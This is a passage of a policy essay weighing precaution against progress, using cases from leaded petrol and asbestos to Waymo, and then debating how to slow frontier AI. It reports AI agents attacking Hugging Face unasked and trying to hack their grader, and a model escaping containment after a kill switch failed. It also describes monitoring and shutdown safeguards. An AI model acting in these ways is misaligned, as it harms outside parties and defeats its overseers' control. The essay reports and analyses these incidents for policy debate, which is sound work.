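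Sachs (2011) replies in *Rescuing the Strong Precautionary Principle from Its Critics* that shifting the burden of proof gives companies a reason to study the dangers of their own products. American drug law already works roughly like this. Nobody may sell a new medicine until its maker has shown that it is safe and effective, and companies still bring dozens of new medicines to market every year.

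Sunstein's argument is decisive against a rule to avoid every possible harm, but much weaker against a rule that names one kind of activity and specifies what the developer has to show. Even a perfectly clear rule, however, can cause more deaths than it prevents.

### Safety from mistakes, money and knowledge

The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky argued in his 1988 book *Searching for Safety* that people mostly become safer by trying things, making mistakes and correcting them. The Competitive Enterprise Institute's *Risks in the Modern World* contrasts this with "trial without error", the demand that nobody try anything until they can be sure it will go well. Wildavsky held to his view after the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. In *Trial Without Error*, a letter dated four days after the accident began, he replied that accidents show that risk is part of life (Wildavsky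 1979).

Wildavsky also thought that wealth protects people, because richer people eat better, live in safer places and see doctors more often. An expensive safety rule can therefore kill people by making them poorer. In 1999 the economists Randall Lutter, John Morrall and Kip Viscusi estimated that every $15 million of regulatory cost leads to about one death. If they are right, a rule that costs $1.5 billion has to save more than 100 lives to reduce deaths overall.

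The think tank AEI has used Wildavsky's argument to oppose SB 1047, a California AI safety bill that the governor vetoed in 2024. AEI objected that the bill assumed a government committee could choose the right safety measures. That worry is fair for detailed technical rules, but the bill left developers to write their own safety plans.

In *The Beginning of Infinity*, David Deutsch calls the precautionary principle "blind pessimism", because people who follow it avoid whatever they don't know to be safe and so assume that their present way of life is safe. Medieval towns needed to know about germs to escape the Black Death. Banning inventions would not have saved them, and nobody could have planned the discovery of germs as a defence against plague. Deutsch therefore favours faster growth of knowledge.

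That is a strong argument against slowing research in general. It supports releasing more powerful AI less clearly, because researchers who spend a year learning how to control AI also add to knowledge. Deutsch's side could reply, as e/acc does, that people can learn some things only by building the system.

Max More proposed a rival rule in *The Proactionary Principle*, based largely on the transhumanist Extropy Institute's 2004 summit. A revised version from 2005 starts from people's freedom to innovate. Under it, anyone who wants to restrict a technology should count the opportunities lost as fully as the harms avoided, and the restriction should be in proportion to the danger.

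More's proactionary principle is less reckless than its name suggests. According to Econlib (2007), it gives irreversible harms priority over temporary ones, and more certain threats priority over less certain ones. These two rules conflict in the case of human extinction from AI, which would be irreversible but is far from certain. In practice, the proactionary principle and the weak precautionary principle both involve weighing benefits against drawbacks. They differ mainly in who bears the burden of proof when the evidence is inconclusive.

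### When an error is final

Longtermists can accept almost everything Wildavsky wrote about ordinary accidents, but they reply that people can learn from a mistake only if somebody survives it. Bostrom wrote in a 2002 paper that with existential risks there is "no opportunity to learn from errors". Wildavsky himself agreed, according to Contemporary Thinkers' *Aaron Wildavsky*, that society should sometimes try to prevent large harms in advance.

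A hypothetical example shows why it matters whether people can undo a mistake. A product is worth 100 units if it is safe, but has a 10% chance of being harmful. A year of research would show whether it is harmful, at a loss of 10 units.

| If the product turns out to be harmful | Release it now | Wait a year, then release it only if it is safe |
|---|---|---|
| The maker recalls it after a loss of 50 | 85 | 80 |
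| The loss is 2,000 and permanent | −110 | 80 |

*Irreversible and Catastrophic* (Sunstein 2006) bases a narrower principle on this reasoning. When a harm is irreversible and regulators know little about it, they should give something up to keep the option of preventing it later. But in the example, waiting is worthwhile only because the research settles the question. If a year of research revealed nothing, waiting would only lose 10 units.

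The critics' best answer is that nobody knows beforehand which errors are irreversible. If governments treat every new technology as a possible last mistake, they end up with the rule that forbids everything. Sunstein (2008), in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*, adds that every loss is irreversible in one sense, because time runs only forwards. Delay can also cause irreversible losses, as when a patient dies while waiting for a drug.

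The history of refrigeration supports the critics. Around 1930, manufacturers began replacing poisonous refrigerants with chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which seemed safe. Chemists first warned in 1974 that CFCs could destroy the ozone layer. Paul Crutzen, who shared a Nobel Prize for research on ozone, later pointed out that industry might have used bromine instead of chlorine. Bromine destroys ozone much faster, and Crutzen thought it would have caused a catastrophic ozone hole everywhere, in every season, by the 1970s. A precautionary rule might not have helped, because for decades nobody had thought of the danger.

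However, people can sometimes identify a possibly final error in advance, although even experts may still get the calculation wrong. Before the first nuclear test in 1945, physicists worried that the explosion might set fire to the atmosphere, and they correctly calculated that it would not. In 1954, another group expected a hydrogen bomb to yield about 6 megatons, but it yielded 15 because they had overlooked a reaction in one of its ingredients.

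Longtermists can be selective about which inventions they suspect. A faulty toaster harms one household, and its maker can recall it. An engineered virus or an AI that copies itself could spread worldwide and might be impossible to stop. Technologies with those features warrant closer examination before release, even if the features don't perfectly predict which technologies will cause harm.

They don't justify eliminating the worst case regardless of the consequences. *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, which mentions AI as a possible application, warns that doing so goes badly wrong when it imposes high risks of its own or gives up a possible "miracle". Supporters of fast AI development think that trying to eliminate AI's worst case would do both.

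### Deaths from too much caution

After the Fukushima accident in 2011, Germany shut down almost half of its nuclear reactors within months and closed the rest by 2023. The economists Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschenes and Akshaya Jha used hourly data from power plants to estimate how much each would have produced without the shutdowns. They found that coal plants and imports had replaced most of the nuclear power. According to their model, the extra air pollution killed about 1,100 people a year.

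One estimate puts the eventual cancer deaths in Europe from the Chernobyl disaster at about 16,000. Germany's shutdown would prevent as many deaths as it caused only if its reactors would otherwise have had a disaster of that size about every 15 years. The estimate of 1,100 deaths from the shutdown comes from a pollution model rather than death certificates, but the conclusion would hold even if the figure were several times too high. Germany could also have saved lives while still phasing out its reactors, by closing coal plants first.

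After the Fukushima accident, Japan shut down all its reactors and imported more fossil fuel, which raised electricity prices. Matthew Neidell, Shinsuke Uchida and Marcella Veronesi compared deaths in cold weather across regions where prices rose by different amounts. They estimated that more expensive heating led to at least 1,280 deaths between 2011 and 2014 in 21 cities with 28% of Japan's population. If the rest of the country responded the same way, the total would be about 4,600. The evacuation around the Fukushima plant led to roughly 1,200 deaths, and researchers expected about 130 from radiation.

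Golden Rice is a harder case. Scientists modified it to contain beta-carotene, which the body turns into vitamin A, because vitamin A deficiency blinds and kills many children in poor countries. Justus Wesseler and David Zilberman estimated in 2014 that India had lost about 1.4 million years of life to a decade of delay. They assumed the rice could have been on sale for most of that time. But the first version, from 2000, contained little beta-carotene, a much better one appeared only in 2005, and breeders then struggled to match the yields of ordinary rice. Regulation and protest caused some of the delay, but probably much less than all of it. More recently the law has clearly been an obstacle. The Philippines approved commercial planting in 2021, and in 2024 an appeals court revoked the permit until the government could prove the rice safe.

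The United States shortened the wait for new medicines without lowering the standard of proof. Under a 1992 law, drug companies pay fees that the Food and Drug Administration uses to hire more reviewers. Reviews became faster, so part of the delay had evidently come from a shortage of staff. Tomas Philipson and colleagues estimated in 2008 that the faster reviews had gained patients the equivalent of 140,000 to 310,000 years of life, and that patients had lost at most 56,000 to drugs that companies later withdrew as unsafe. These totals are rough because the researchers converted economic gains into years of life.

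### Deaths from too little caution

The same agency's slowness saved many American children from thalidomide, a sedative that went on sale in West Germany in 1957 and that doctors prescribed for morning sickness. It caused severe defects in about 10,000 babies worldwide. Only 17 known cases were in the United States, where the reviewer Frances Kelsey kept asking the manufacturer for better evidence. Her early doubts were about nerve damage in adults. This partly answers Deutsch, because it shows that demanding evidence about a known danger can also protect people from an undiscovered one.

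Leaded petrol shows what can happen when critics carry the burden of proof. More than a dozen American workers died making the lead additive in the 1920s, and public health experts warned against spreading lead through city air. A federal committee found no good reason for a ban. For decades Robert Kehoe, the industry's main medical adviser, insisted that companies should go on selling leaded petrol until someone proved that it harmed the public. Algeria, the last country to sell it for cars, stopped in 2021. Michael McFarland and colleagues estimate that childhood exposure lowered the IQ of Americans alive in 2015 by a total of 824 million points, an average of between two and three points each.

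A British factory inspector reported the harm from asbestos dust in 1898, and Britain completed its ban a century later. The Netherlands banned asbestos in 1993. According to a Dutch estimate, a ban in 1965, when the link with a deadly cancer was plausible but unproved, would have prevented about 34,000 cases of disease.

Governments moved faster on CFCs, signing the Montreal Protocol in 1987, before scientists had fully established what was causing the ozone hole over Antarctica. The US Environmental Protection Agency estimates that the treaty will prevent 2.3 million skin cancer deaths among Americans born by 2100. Industry found substitutes fairly quickly, so the precaution was also cheap.

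For a 2013 European Environment Agency report, Steffen Foss Hansen and Joel Tickner checked 88 scares that critics of precaution had called false alarms, and judged that only four were. One was the 1976 swine flu scare, when the United States vaccinated over 40 million people against an epidemic that never came, and the vaccine paralysed several hundred of them. In most of the other cases the danger was real, scientists were still arguing about it, or governments had never acted on the alarm.

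The review is good evidence that regulators seldom act against wholly imaginary dangers. But a precaution against a real danger can kill more people than it saves. Germany's nuclear shutdown would not count as a false alarm, because radiation is dangerous. A list of public controversies also leaves out useful products that companies never developed because approval would have cost too much.

### Driverless cars

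Waymo's taxis had driven 271 million miles without a human driver by June 2026. They were in 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, and the company calculates that human drivers in the same areas would have had 3.77. By its estimates, the taxis had 82% fewer injury crashes, or 841 fewer in total, and 95% fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths.

Waymo has an interest in the result, but it publishes its data, and independent researchers broadly agree. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), from the insurer-funded IIHS, covers 50 million earlier miles and finds 81% fewer injury crashes. Among crashes serious enough to report to the police, the reduction was 68% overall but only 35% in San Francisco.

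On 11 November 2026 California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways. Three of them had entered a closed construction zone six days earlier, and another had tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) reports that the state acted because such incidents kept recurring after earlier corrections. Waymo said nobody had been hurt and then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide. It must show that its cars can respond safely to construction zones and emergency vehicles before they can return to California's freeways, according to *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026).

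Those terms put the burden of proof on the company, as the Wingspread statement does, but only for freeways. The impressive safety figures don't show that the state's decision was wrong, because they cover only surface streets.

The figures have other gaps. Waymo says it has driven too few miles to judge deaths. NHTSA's *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities and Fatality Rate in 2025* (2026) puts the US road death rate at 1.10 per 100 million miles, so average drivers would have had about three deaths over Waymo's distance. A fleet no safer than those drivers would still have no deaths over that distance about one time in 20. Snow is rare in the cities covered, and the totals combine many versions of the software. An average also doesn't measure the chance that one bad update makes thousands of cars fail on the same day.

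Waymo now drives about 50 million miles a quarter, according to El Español's *Waymo suma 50 millones de millas autónomas cada trimestre* (2026). If a year's delay stopped the whole service and people drove the same 200 million miles, there would be about 620 more injury crashes, 40 of them serious or fatal, and perhaps two more deaths. These estimates are probably too high, because nearly half of Waymo's miles in California carry no passenger, as Hubbard (2026) reports in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*. If people drove only half the distance, there would be about 240 more injury crashes.

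The delay leads to far more deaths if it makes every stage of the national adoption of driverless cars a year late. The additional deaths then equal the number of lives the cars would save in one year once adoption is complete, spread over the decades that adoption takes. The table assumes that without driverless cars, annual road deaths would stay at the 2025 level of 36,640.

| Share of US driving that driverless cars eventually do | Reduction in deaths per mile | Lives lost to a one-year delay |
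|---|---|---|
| Half | 50% | 9,200 |
| Half | 80% | 14,700 |
| All | 80% | 29,300 |

A freeway ban on one company in one state would fall far short of these totals unless it discouraged the whole industry. A brief ban might even save lives on balance if it prevented a crash that would delay driverless cars by years. Another driverless taxi company, Cruise, lost its California permit in 2023 after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian, and its owner closed the service the following year.

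Waiting for near-perfect autonomous cars is much harder to defend. RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* describes a model by Nidhi Kalra and David Groves in which allowing the cars once they are slightly better than human drivers could save hundreds of thousands of lives over 30 years. Early cars save some lives at once, and engineers use the cars' mistakes to improve later ones. The argument works because each crash harms only a few people, and everyone else can still correct the fault.

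### From recoverable harms to extinction

These cases are good evidence about how institutions behave. Companies denied harm for decades, frightened governments closed the safer power plants first, and even clear mistakes took a long time to correct. Leaded petrol stayed on sale for almost a century. Society survived that delay, despite great harm, but if an AI system escaped control, people might have only days to respond. Accelerationists who expect society to fix AI's problems as they appear should worry about how slow past corrections were.

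The same cases can't show how often a technology causes extinction. Suppose governments delay 100 technologies by a year each, and each delay leads to 10,000 deaths. If none of the technologies could have killed everyone, the policy has wasted a million lives. If one of them would have killed everyone and the delay prevented it, the policy has saved 8.3 billion. In both scenarios, caution looks like a mistake in the other 99 cases. On average, the policy saves as many lives as it loses if it has a 1 in 8,300 chance of preventing such a disaster, and counting past false alarms can't settle whether the chance is that high.

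Small failures can still be a warning of a large one when the same fault would cause both. California acted on incidents that injured nobody because a car that enters a closed lane may one day hit a worker there. AI developers can look for similar warnings, such as a system that resists being switched off during a test. Good behaviour in tests is less informative, because an AI that can't yet escape human control has never faced the most important choice, which is whether to escape when it can. A Waymo car's past record is more informative because its next mile is on much the same streets as its last million.

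## Whether slowing AI would lower the risk

A delay makes people safer only if the AI they eventually build is less dangerous than the AI they would have built sooner. Many critics expect it to be more dangerous. They think a pause would mostly restrain careful developers and could end in a sudden jump in capability, or never end.

Few people in AI safety wanted to discuss slowing AI when Katja Grace wrote *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022). She complained that they would spend a decade trying to design a perfectly safe superintelligence but dismissed a slowdown as too ambitious. Yet societies often hold back valuable technologies. No treaty stops countries from competing to clone people or edit their genes, but hardly anyone tries, and China imprisoned a scientist who edited babies' genes.

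Her examples show that people can refuse a technology, although nobody has invested nearly as much in cloning as in AI. One example also supports the critics' case against caution. American regulators banned human trials of vaccines against strep A bacteria for about 30 years, while the bacteria killed 500,000 people a year worldwide.

In *AI pause will likely backfire*, the AI researcher Nora Belrose (2023) responds to the campaign for a pause. Belrose distinguishes the pause that campaigners would design from the one that governments would probably impose, and argues that the government version would make a catastrophe more likely.

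### If only careful developers slow down

Belrose expects some countries to stay out of any pause, because they could gain enormous economic and military benefits from AI. The least careful researchers would then work for companies in those countries, perhaps remotely, and illegal laboratories would rent computers abroad. Bostrom adds that an exemption for national security could push AI work into the military, where outsiders would see less of it.

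Suppose a careful company has an 80% chance of building superintelligence first, with a 10% risk of catastrophe if it does. A reckless rival has the other 20% chance, and its risk of catastrophe would be 20%. The total risk is 12%. If the careful company spends an extra year on safety, it cuts its own risk to 8% but gives the rival time to catch up. The total falls only if the careful company still has more than a two-thirds chance of being first.

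Grace replies that the rival may have less reason to race than people assume. In one of her games, two players decide whether to build AI, and each player who builds gives up one unit. If anyone builds, there is some chance of a disaster in which both players lose ten units. If only one player builds and there is no disaster, that player takes ten units from the other. Grace works through a 50% chance of disaster, and the table applies the same payoffs to other levels of risk.

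| Chance of disaster if anyone builds | Best choice if the other player holds back | Best choice if the other player builds |
|---|---|---|
| Below 45% | Build | Build |
| 45% to 90% | Hold back | Build |
| Above 90% | Hold back | Hold back |

Most estimates of the risk from AI are well below 45%, so with these payoffs both players would race. But extinction is far worse than losing a race. If it is ten times as bad, a player whose rival holds back should also hold back once the risk passes about 8%. Each player must still be able to see that the other is holding back, because racing remains the best response to a rival who races.

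Grace also built a model in which each side divides its effort between safety and speed. In one example, the rival cares only about speed, and uncontrolled AI has a 7% chance of killing everyone. Safety work helps the rival half as much as it helps the side that does it. The other side's best strategy is to put everything into safety, even though that guarantees losing the race, because it makes the rival's AI much safer. Grace doubts that the models are very good and says the answer changes with the assumptions. A careless rival might also ignore the safety work, and then losing the race would achieve very little.

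### If unused computing power builds up

Most proposals for a pause cover the training of AI but not the design of better chips. Between 2006 and 2021, the computing power that a given sum could buy doubled every two and a half years. Belrose calculates that at that rate, it would grow 16-fold during a ten-year pause. Companies could then train far more powerful models as soon as the pause ended, without the gradual steps that let researchers learn from each model before building the next. Bostrom points out that algorithms would keep improving too. If a pause lasted long enough, people might be able to run superintelligence on home computers, which no government could control.

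A longer pause would produce a larger jump. At the same rate of improvement, chips would offer 15% more computing power per dollar after six months and 74% more after two years. Governments could also lift a pause gradually, but Belrose doubts that they would keep to a careful schedule, particularly if other countries were catching up. Belrose also thinks that even a gradual end would leave AI improving faster than it would have without the pause.

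This is a serious objection to a ban on training that lasts a decade and then ends suddenly, but a weak one to a delay of a few weeks or a rule that slows training without stopping it.

### If safety research needs advanced systems

Belrose, like Wildavsky, stresses learning from mistakes. A pause in 2023 would have limited safety researchers to models no more powerful than GPT-4. Belrose thinks they would have learned little, citing the years before 2020, when researchers had no general-purpose AI to study and produced mostly theories that turned out to be of little use.

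Amodei agrees that slowing down in 2023 would have taught researchers little. He compares it to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria, because the models could not yet deceive people or carry out cyberattacks to any significant degree. He thinks researchers can learn a great deal about what goes wrong from the models of 2026. If he is right, the best argument against a pause in 2023 now supports slowing down, provided researchers can keep working with the strongest models.

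Belrose was also more hopeful about controlling AI. Researchers can inspect and change every connection in an artificial neural network, which nobody can do with a brain. Belrose argued that training would almost certainly weaken any secret plan to kill people, because the plan would not help the AI score well. Readers replied that a model might learn to behave well only in situations like those in training.

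An incident in July 2026 supports the readers' view. During a test, a swarm of OpenAI's AI agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, although nobody had asked them to and the attack had nothing to do with their task. They also tried to hack the system that graded them. The agents did little damage and showed no sign of wanting to kill anyone, but their training had not taught them to stay within their instructions.

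Bostrom's timing tables suggest that researchers may learn most from a late pause. He warns that people may decide a pause that came too early was pointless and refuse a later one that would have helped. Ignored warnings could also discredit the people who gave them if no disaster follows. That has not happened so far. Companies ignored the 2023 call for a six-month pause and no catastrophe followed, but three years later several of their leaders endorsed slowing down.

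### If temporary controls become permanent

Some moratoriums have ended quickly, and others have turned into lasting bans. *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* counts the 1974 moratorium on recombinant DNA research, which combines genes from different organisms, among the short ones. Biologists agreed on safety rules the next year and resumed the work. In 1982 the International Whaling Commission voted to suspend commercial whaling and promised to review the decision by 1990, but the ban is still in force.

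Bostrom suggests how a short AI pause could become permanent even if everyone wanted it to end. Leaders might keep delaying superintelligence, just as a swimmer who has decided to get into cold water may keep putting it off for another minute. This would be especially likely if the leaders were neither old nor ill and so had time to wait. Rivals would normally force them to decide, but a single world authority would have none. Belrose worries that any government strong enough to enforce a worldwide pause could become a permanent tyranny.

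These dangers depend on who imposes the pause. The table follows Bostrom's comparison.

| Kind of pause | What would end it | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| The leading company uses up its lead | A rival catches up | It may be too short to help |
| One government stops AI development | The government changes its mind | Work moves abroad or into the military |
| Many countries ban new frontier systems | The countries agree to end the ban | Some cheat, or the ban and its enforcers become permanent |

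Bostrom finds a pause by the leading company relatively attractive because it needs no new authority and ends by itself. People who think safety research will take many years see little value in such a pause because it could end before the research is done.

### Amodei's plan

Amodei gave two reasons for his September 2026 call to slow down. First, AI had begun to speed up the development of its own successors, a process called recursive self-improvement, and he feared it could outpace people's ability to control the results. Second, the attack on Hugging Face made him worry that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with similar faults could use a network of hijacked computers to take over the entire internet, perhaps causing hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

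He proposed three steps:

1. Outside evaluators work inside each leading AI company, with nearly the same access as employees. Anthropic committed itself to this at once.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the speed of AI progress, with help from their governments where the law would otherwise get in the way.
3. Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify them.

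He thought an extra year or two before AI reached critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk, if researchers used it well.

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 30 November 2026) outlines a law to carry this out. The law would require companies to assess their models' risks, submit to outside testing and let the evaluators in. It would also limit recursive self-improvement and regulate the pace of AI development. Amodei still rejects a full stop as "both infeasible and undesirable". He thinks that AI has great benefits, that people can build it safely, and that authoritarian states must not build it first. He writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe AI could not be made safe.

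Dario Amodei's most specific proposal is a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a company could use a much more capable new model to help build its successors. Anthropic will try a 14-day version. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimates that if companies applied the longer wait to every improvement from January 2027, AI would take over AI research about two months later than otherwise and become able to do nearly all office work about three and a half to five months later. By the same estimate, the 14-day wait would delay those points by about two weeks and four weeks, respectively. Anthropic also delayed the first, longest stage of training one model by six weeks, but Lifland's modeling suggests that this would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because other research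 continued.

The estimates are very uncertain, but they fall well short of the year or two that Amodei said would greatly reduce the risk. A waiting period could still improve safety by allowing time to test a model before it helps build the next one. But supporters who rely on the benefits of an extra year would need other measures to provide most of that delay.

### OpenAI's two pauses

Sacks wanted companies to slow down without new rules, and OpenAI had already tried this. On 8 August, The Straits Times' *OpenAI pauses AI model work amid cyber concerns* (2026) reported that the company had paused some internal work on Astra, an upcoming model with unusually strong hacking skills. Ten days later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* gave two reasons for a wider slowdown: the Hugging Face attack and early evidence that Astra might have reached the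 company's "critical" threshold for cyber capability.

OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results, on the newest models it meant to release. 刘 (2026) reports in *“急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周* that the pause lasted two weeks, after which some work resumed while the largest planned run stayed on hold. OpenAI used smaller runs to check its safeguards. It also extended a monitoring system designed to raise an alarm within 30 minutes of suspicious activity, which uses about 20% as much computing power as the activity it monitors. Heath (2026) adds in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that the company shifted resources towards safety.

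On 20 September an OpenAI research model found a gap in the filter meant to block its internet access. It escaped its restricted environment and the kill switch failed, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment, and its kill switch failed* (2026). OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October. By November it was training them without an internet connection and could stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order to do so, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026).

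The pauses are good evidence that a company can stop for days or weeks and use the time to repair particular faults. They are weaker evidence that pausing reduces the larger danger, because a better filter and a faster off switch don't make a model more disposed to obey. Outsiders also had to rely on OpenAI's own account for much of this. Some commentators quoted in the Chinese report wondered whether "safety" might become an excuse for a training run that had gone badly. Evaluators inside the company could help settle such doubts.

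Accelerationists have their own reason to welcome some delays. Rao (2026), in *The Accelerationist Case for Frontier Pacing*, adapts a military saying: "Slow AI is smooth AI, smooth AI is fast AI". An accident can delay a technology for longer than the precautions that would have prevented it, as happened with Cruise's driverless taxis. Someone who wants AI as soon as possible should accept a week of extra testing if it has more than a one in ten chance of preventing a ten-week shutdown. This reasoning supports brief checks but would rarely justify a delay of several years.

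### Limits on capability

Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed instead on 30 November that companies agree on a series of limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026). Developers could pass each limit only after showing that their safeguards were adequate. Altman and Brockman said they would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control.

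Such limits would tie the delay to what AI can do instead of to the calendar, but companies would need a way to measure AI's capabilities. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text, with lower scores meaning better predictions. A model with a perplexity of ten is, on average, as unsure of the next word as if it were choosing among ten equally likely words.

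Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, published his company's figures four days later in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) and offered to collaborate. But he argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game. He also thought a limit on perplexity would push companies towards more reinforcement learning. Because that can make a model much better at a task such as hacking without making it better at predicting text, a company could obey the limit while building a more dangerous model.

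Kaplan objects to the measure, and a set of tests of a model's ability to hack, deceive and do AI research might work better. Lifland prefers to cap the computing power that companies use for AI research. Inspectors could count chips more easily than judge how dangerous a model was, though better algorithms would let companies do more with the same chips.

### Could China and the United States slow down together?

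If the United States slowed down alone, China could catch up. The United States can therefore delay only for as long as its lead allows, plus any time it gains by slowing China. Anthropic argues that democracies have a substantial lead in computing power and should not squander it. Amodei wants to keep the restrictions on chip exports for this reason, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees that the lead is large enough for reasonable precautions. Anthropic is not a neutral judge of export controls, because they would also hold back some of its competitors.

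Lifland doubts that the lead is nearly long enough. He thinks making the risk very small will take many years, so the United States needs a deal with China. He would pause AI research as soon as possible to gain time and show China that the United States is serious, then try very hard to negotiate. If China seemed determined to race anyway, he would have American companies resume, but only as fast as they needed to stay ahead.

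Lifland and Amodei disagree mainly about how long safety research will take, and neither can show that his estimate is right. If the research takes ten years, Lifland's plan is better, because no American lead will last that long. If it takes one year, an immediate pause might use up the lead on unnecessary negotiations.

A deal now looks less far-fetched. China's economic planning agency said on 3 November 2026 that the country would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life of an AI system, according to ifeng's *China fits AI with a 'safety valve'* (2026). That month an essay in *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, warned that advanced models already showed signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment called this the strongest language on existential risk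 to appear in such an authoritative Chinese outlet. The White House has also taken steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents.

None of this commits China to slowing down. A government can fear superintelligence and still want to build it first, and safety standards for Chinese companies would not necessarily delay them. But the essay is evidence against the assumption that Chinese leaders would never take the danger seriously. Grace argued in 2022 that if fear of China is all that prevents the United States from slowing down, China could propose that both do so.

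Both sides would still need to detect cheating. Belrose thinks the ban on chemical weapons is a poor precedent because advanced AI would be far more useful than chemical weapons to a country that broke the agreement. Bostrom describes a more modest deal in which both countries suspend large training runs for a fixed time and let inspectors check that their biggest AI data centres are idle. These inspections would not reveal a small secret project, but they might be enough for a short pause when neither country is ahead.

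### What a proposal has to specify

People can't judge whether a slowdown would lower the risk until its supporters have answered these questions:

1. What has to slow down? A rule might cover training, use inside the company, public release or chip production. Anthropic's six-week delay shows how little one stage may matter if the others continue.
2. Who has to obey, and how far behind is everyone else? The answer should include military projects and foreign companies.
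3. How much later would dangerous capabilities arrive? A 90-day waiting period doesn't necessarily delay them by 90 days.
4. What will researchers do with the time? They should name the problem they hope to solve and the models they need to study.
5. How will outsiders know whether the work has succeeded? Supporters should say in advance which results would justify going ahead and which would justify waiting longer.
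6. Who checks that developers comply, and what happens if a rival cheats?
7. What ends the slowdown, and how quickly? The rule could expire unless legislators renew it, and developers could scale up in steps so that a backlog of chips and algorithms doesn't produce a sudden jump.

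## Who gains from AI safety rules

A slowdown could meet all those conditions and still result from regulatory capture. In 1971 the economist George Stigler argued that industries usually acquire regulation and shape it for their own benefit. A few companies each gain a lot from a favourable rule, while millions of customers each lose a little, so the companies lobby harder.

### Bootleggers and Baptists

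In 1983 the economist Bruce Yandle explained how such rules win public support. Baptists in the American South wanted to ban Sunday alcohol sales because they thought drinking was wrong. Bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, wanted the same ban because they made money when their legal competitors were closed. The Baptists gave politicians a respectable reason to vote for it.

Marc Andreessen applied the "Baptists and bootleggers" model to AI in a June 2023 essay, *Why AI Will Save the World*. His Baptists are people who sincerely fear AI, and his bootleggers are chief executives who would profit if governments approved a few AI companies and kept out start-ups and free models. He expects the bootleggers to win. As a precedent, he says the banks that were "too big to fail" in 2008 grew larger after Congress passed a law to restrain them.

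The evidence from banking is mixed. Much of the growth came from mergers during the crisis, before Congress passed the law in 2010. Almost no new American banks opened afterwards, as Andreessen's account would predict, but the Federal Reserve economists Robert Adams and Jacob Gramlich attributed at least three-quarters of the decline in new banks to low interest rates and a weak economy.

Yandle's model also leaves open whether the Baptists are right. If drinking on Sundays did great harm, the ban could be worth having even though it enriched bootleggers. A legislator considering an AI safety rule has to compare how much it reduces risk with the harm from weaker competition.

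### How rules can favour large companies

Andreessen and Horowitz (2024), in *The Little Tech Agenda*, call bad government policy the greatest threat to "Little Tech", their name for technology start-ups. They argue that companies that began as start-ups "pull the rope ladder up behind them" by seeking "a wall of laws and regulations". Their firm supports or opposes politicians on this issue alone, regardless of party.

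A safety rule can have this effect in three ways. The simplest is a fixed cost. If every developer has to spend $5 million a year on audits and lawyers, a company with revenue of $10 billion loses 0.05% of it, and a start-up with revenue of $10 million loses half.

A start-up that spends $3 million a month and has to wait six months for a licence will have spent $18 million in that time before it can sell anything. An established company can keep selling the product it already has a licence for. Its staff probably know the regulators, and may have helped to write the licensing test.

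Rules can also make it impossible to release open models, which anyone can download, change and run. The developer of an open model can't watch what users do with it or switch off their copies, so a duty to do either amounts to a ban. Lawmakers can avoid this. California's SB 1047, for example, would have required developers to be able to shut down copies of a model only if they controlled those copies.

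In July 2026 David Sacks accused Anthropic of trying to get rid of this kind of competition. *David Sacks Warns Anthropic Doesn't Want Competition* (2026) reports that he objected to labelling Chinese open models as tainted by intellectual property theft. American companies download such models and train them further on their own computers. Sacks named the coding company Cursor and Mira Murati's start-up Thinking Machines, which had both built on the Chinese model Kimi K2.5.

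Open models hold down prices, and companies that sell closed models would gain if open ones disappeared. But nobody can recall an open model that turns out to help people make a biological weapon, and that is true even if its rivals want it banned for their own benefit. A fair rule would put open and closed models through the same test for that ability. It would still affect open models more, because a company can often fix a fault in a closed model after release.

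### Liability instead of approval

When Anthropic and OpenAI called for slower development in September 2026, Sacks told them to go ahead and slow down. He wrote that the easiest way for them not to build superintelligence was to "agree not to build it". *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Sacks rejected the two things the companies wanted along with a slowdown, an antitrust exemption and an approval process. He thought product liability, which lets people sue for harm from a defective product, already gave companies enough reason to be careful.

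Liability has advantages over a licence. A start-up can release its product without asking permission, and no official has to guess which precautions will work. Even the journalist Josh Marshall, who calls Sacks one of "the evil guys" in Talking Points Memo's *AI Frontier Labs and the Loving Hand of Product Liability*, agrees with him that liability is a key issue, because technology companies have long left other people to bear the harm they cause.

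Europe is about to make such lawsuits easier. From 9 December 2026, Constantin notes, EU law will treat standalone software as a product under strict liability, so victims will not have to prove that the maker was negligent. The EU is adopting this rule alongside its AI Act, whereas Sacks wants to rely on liability alone.

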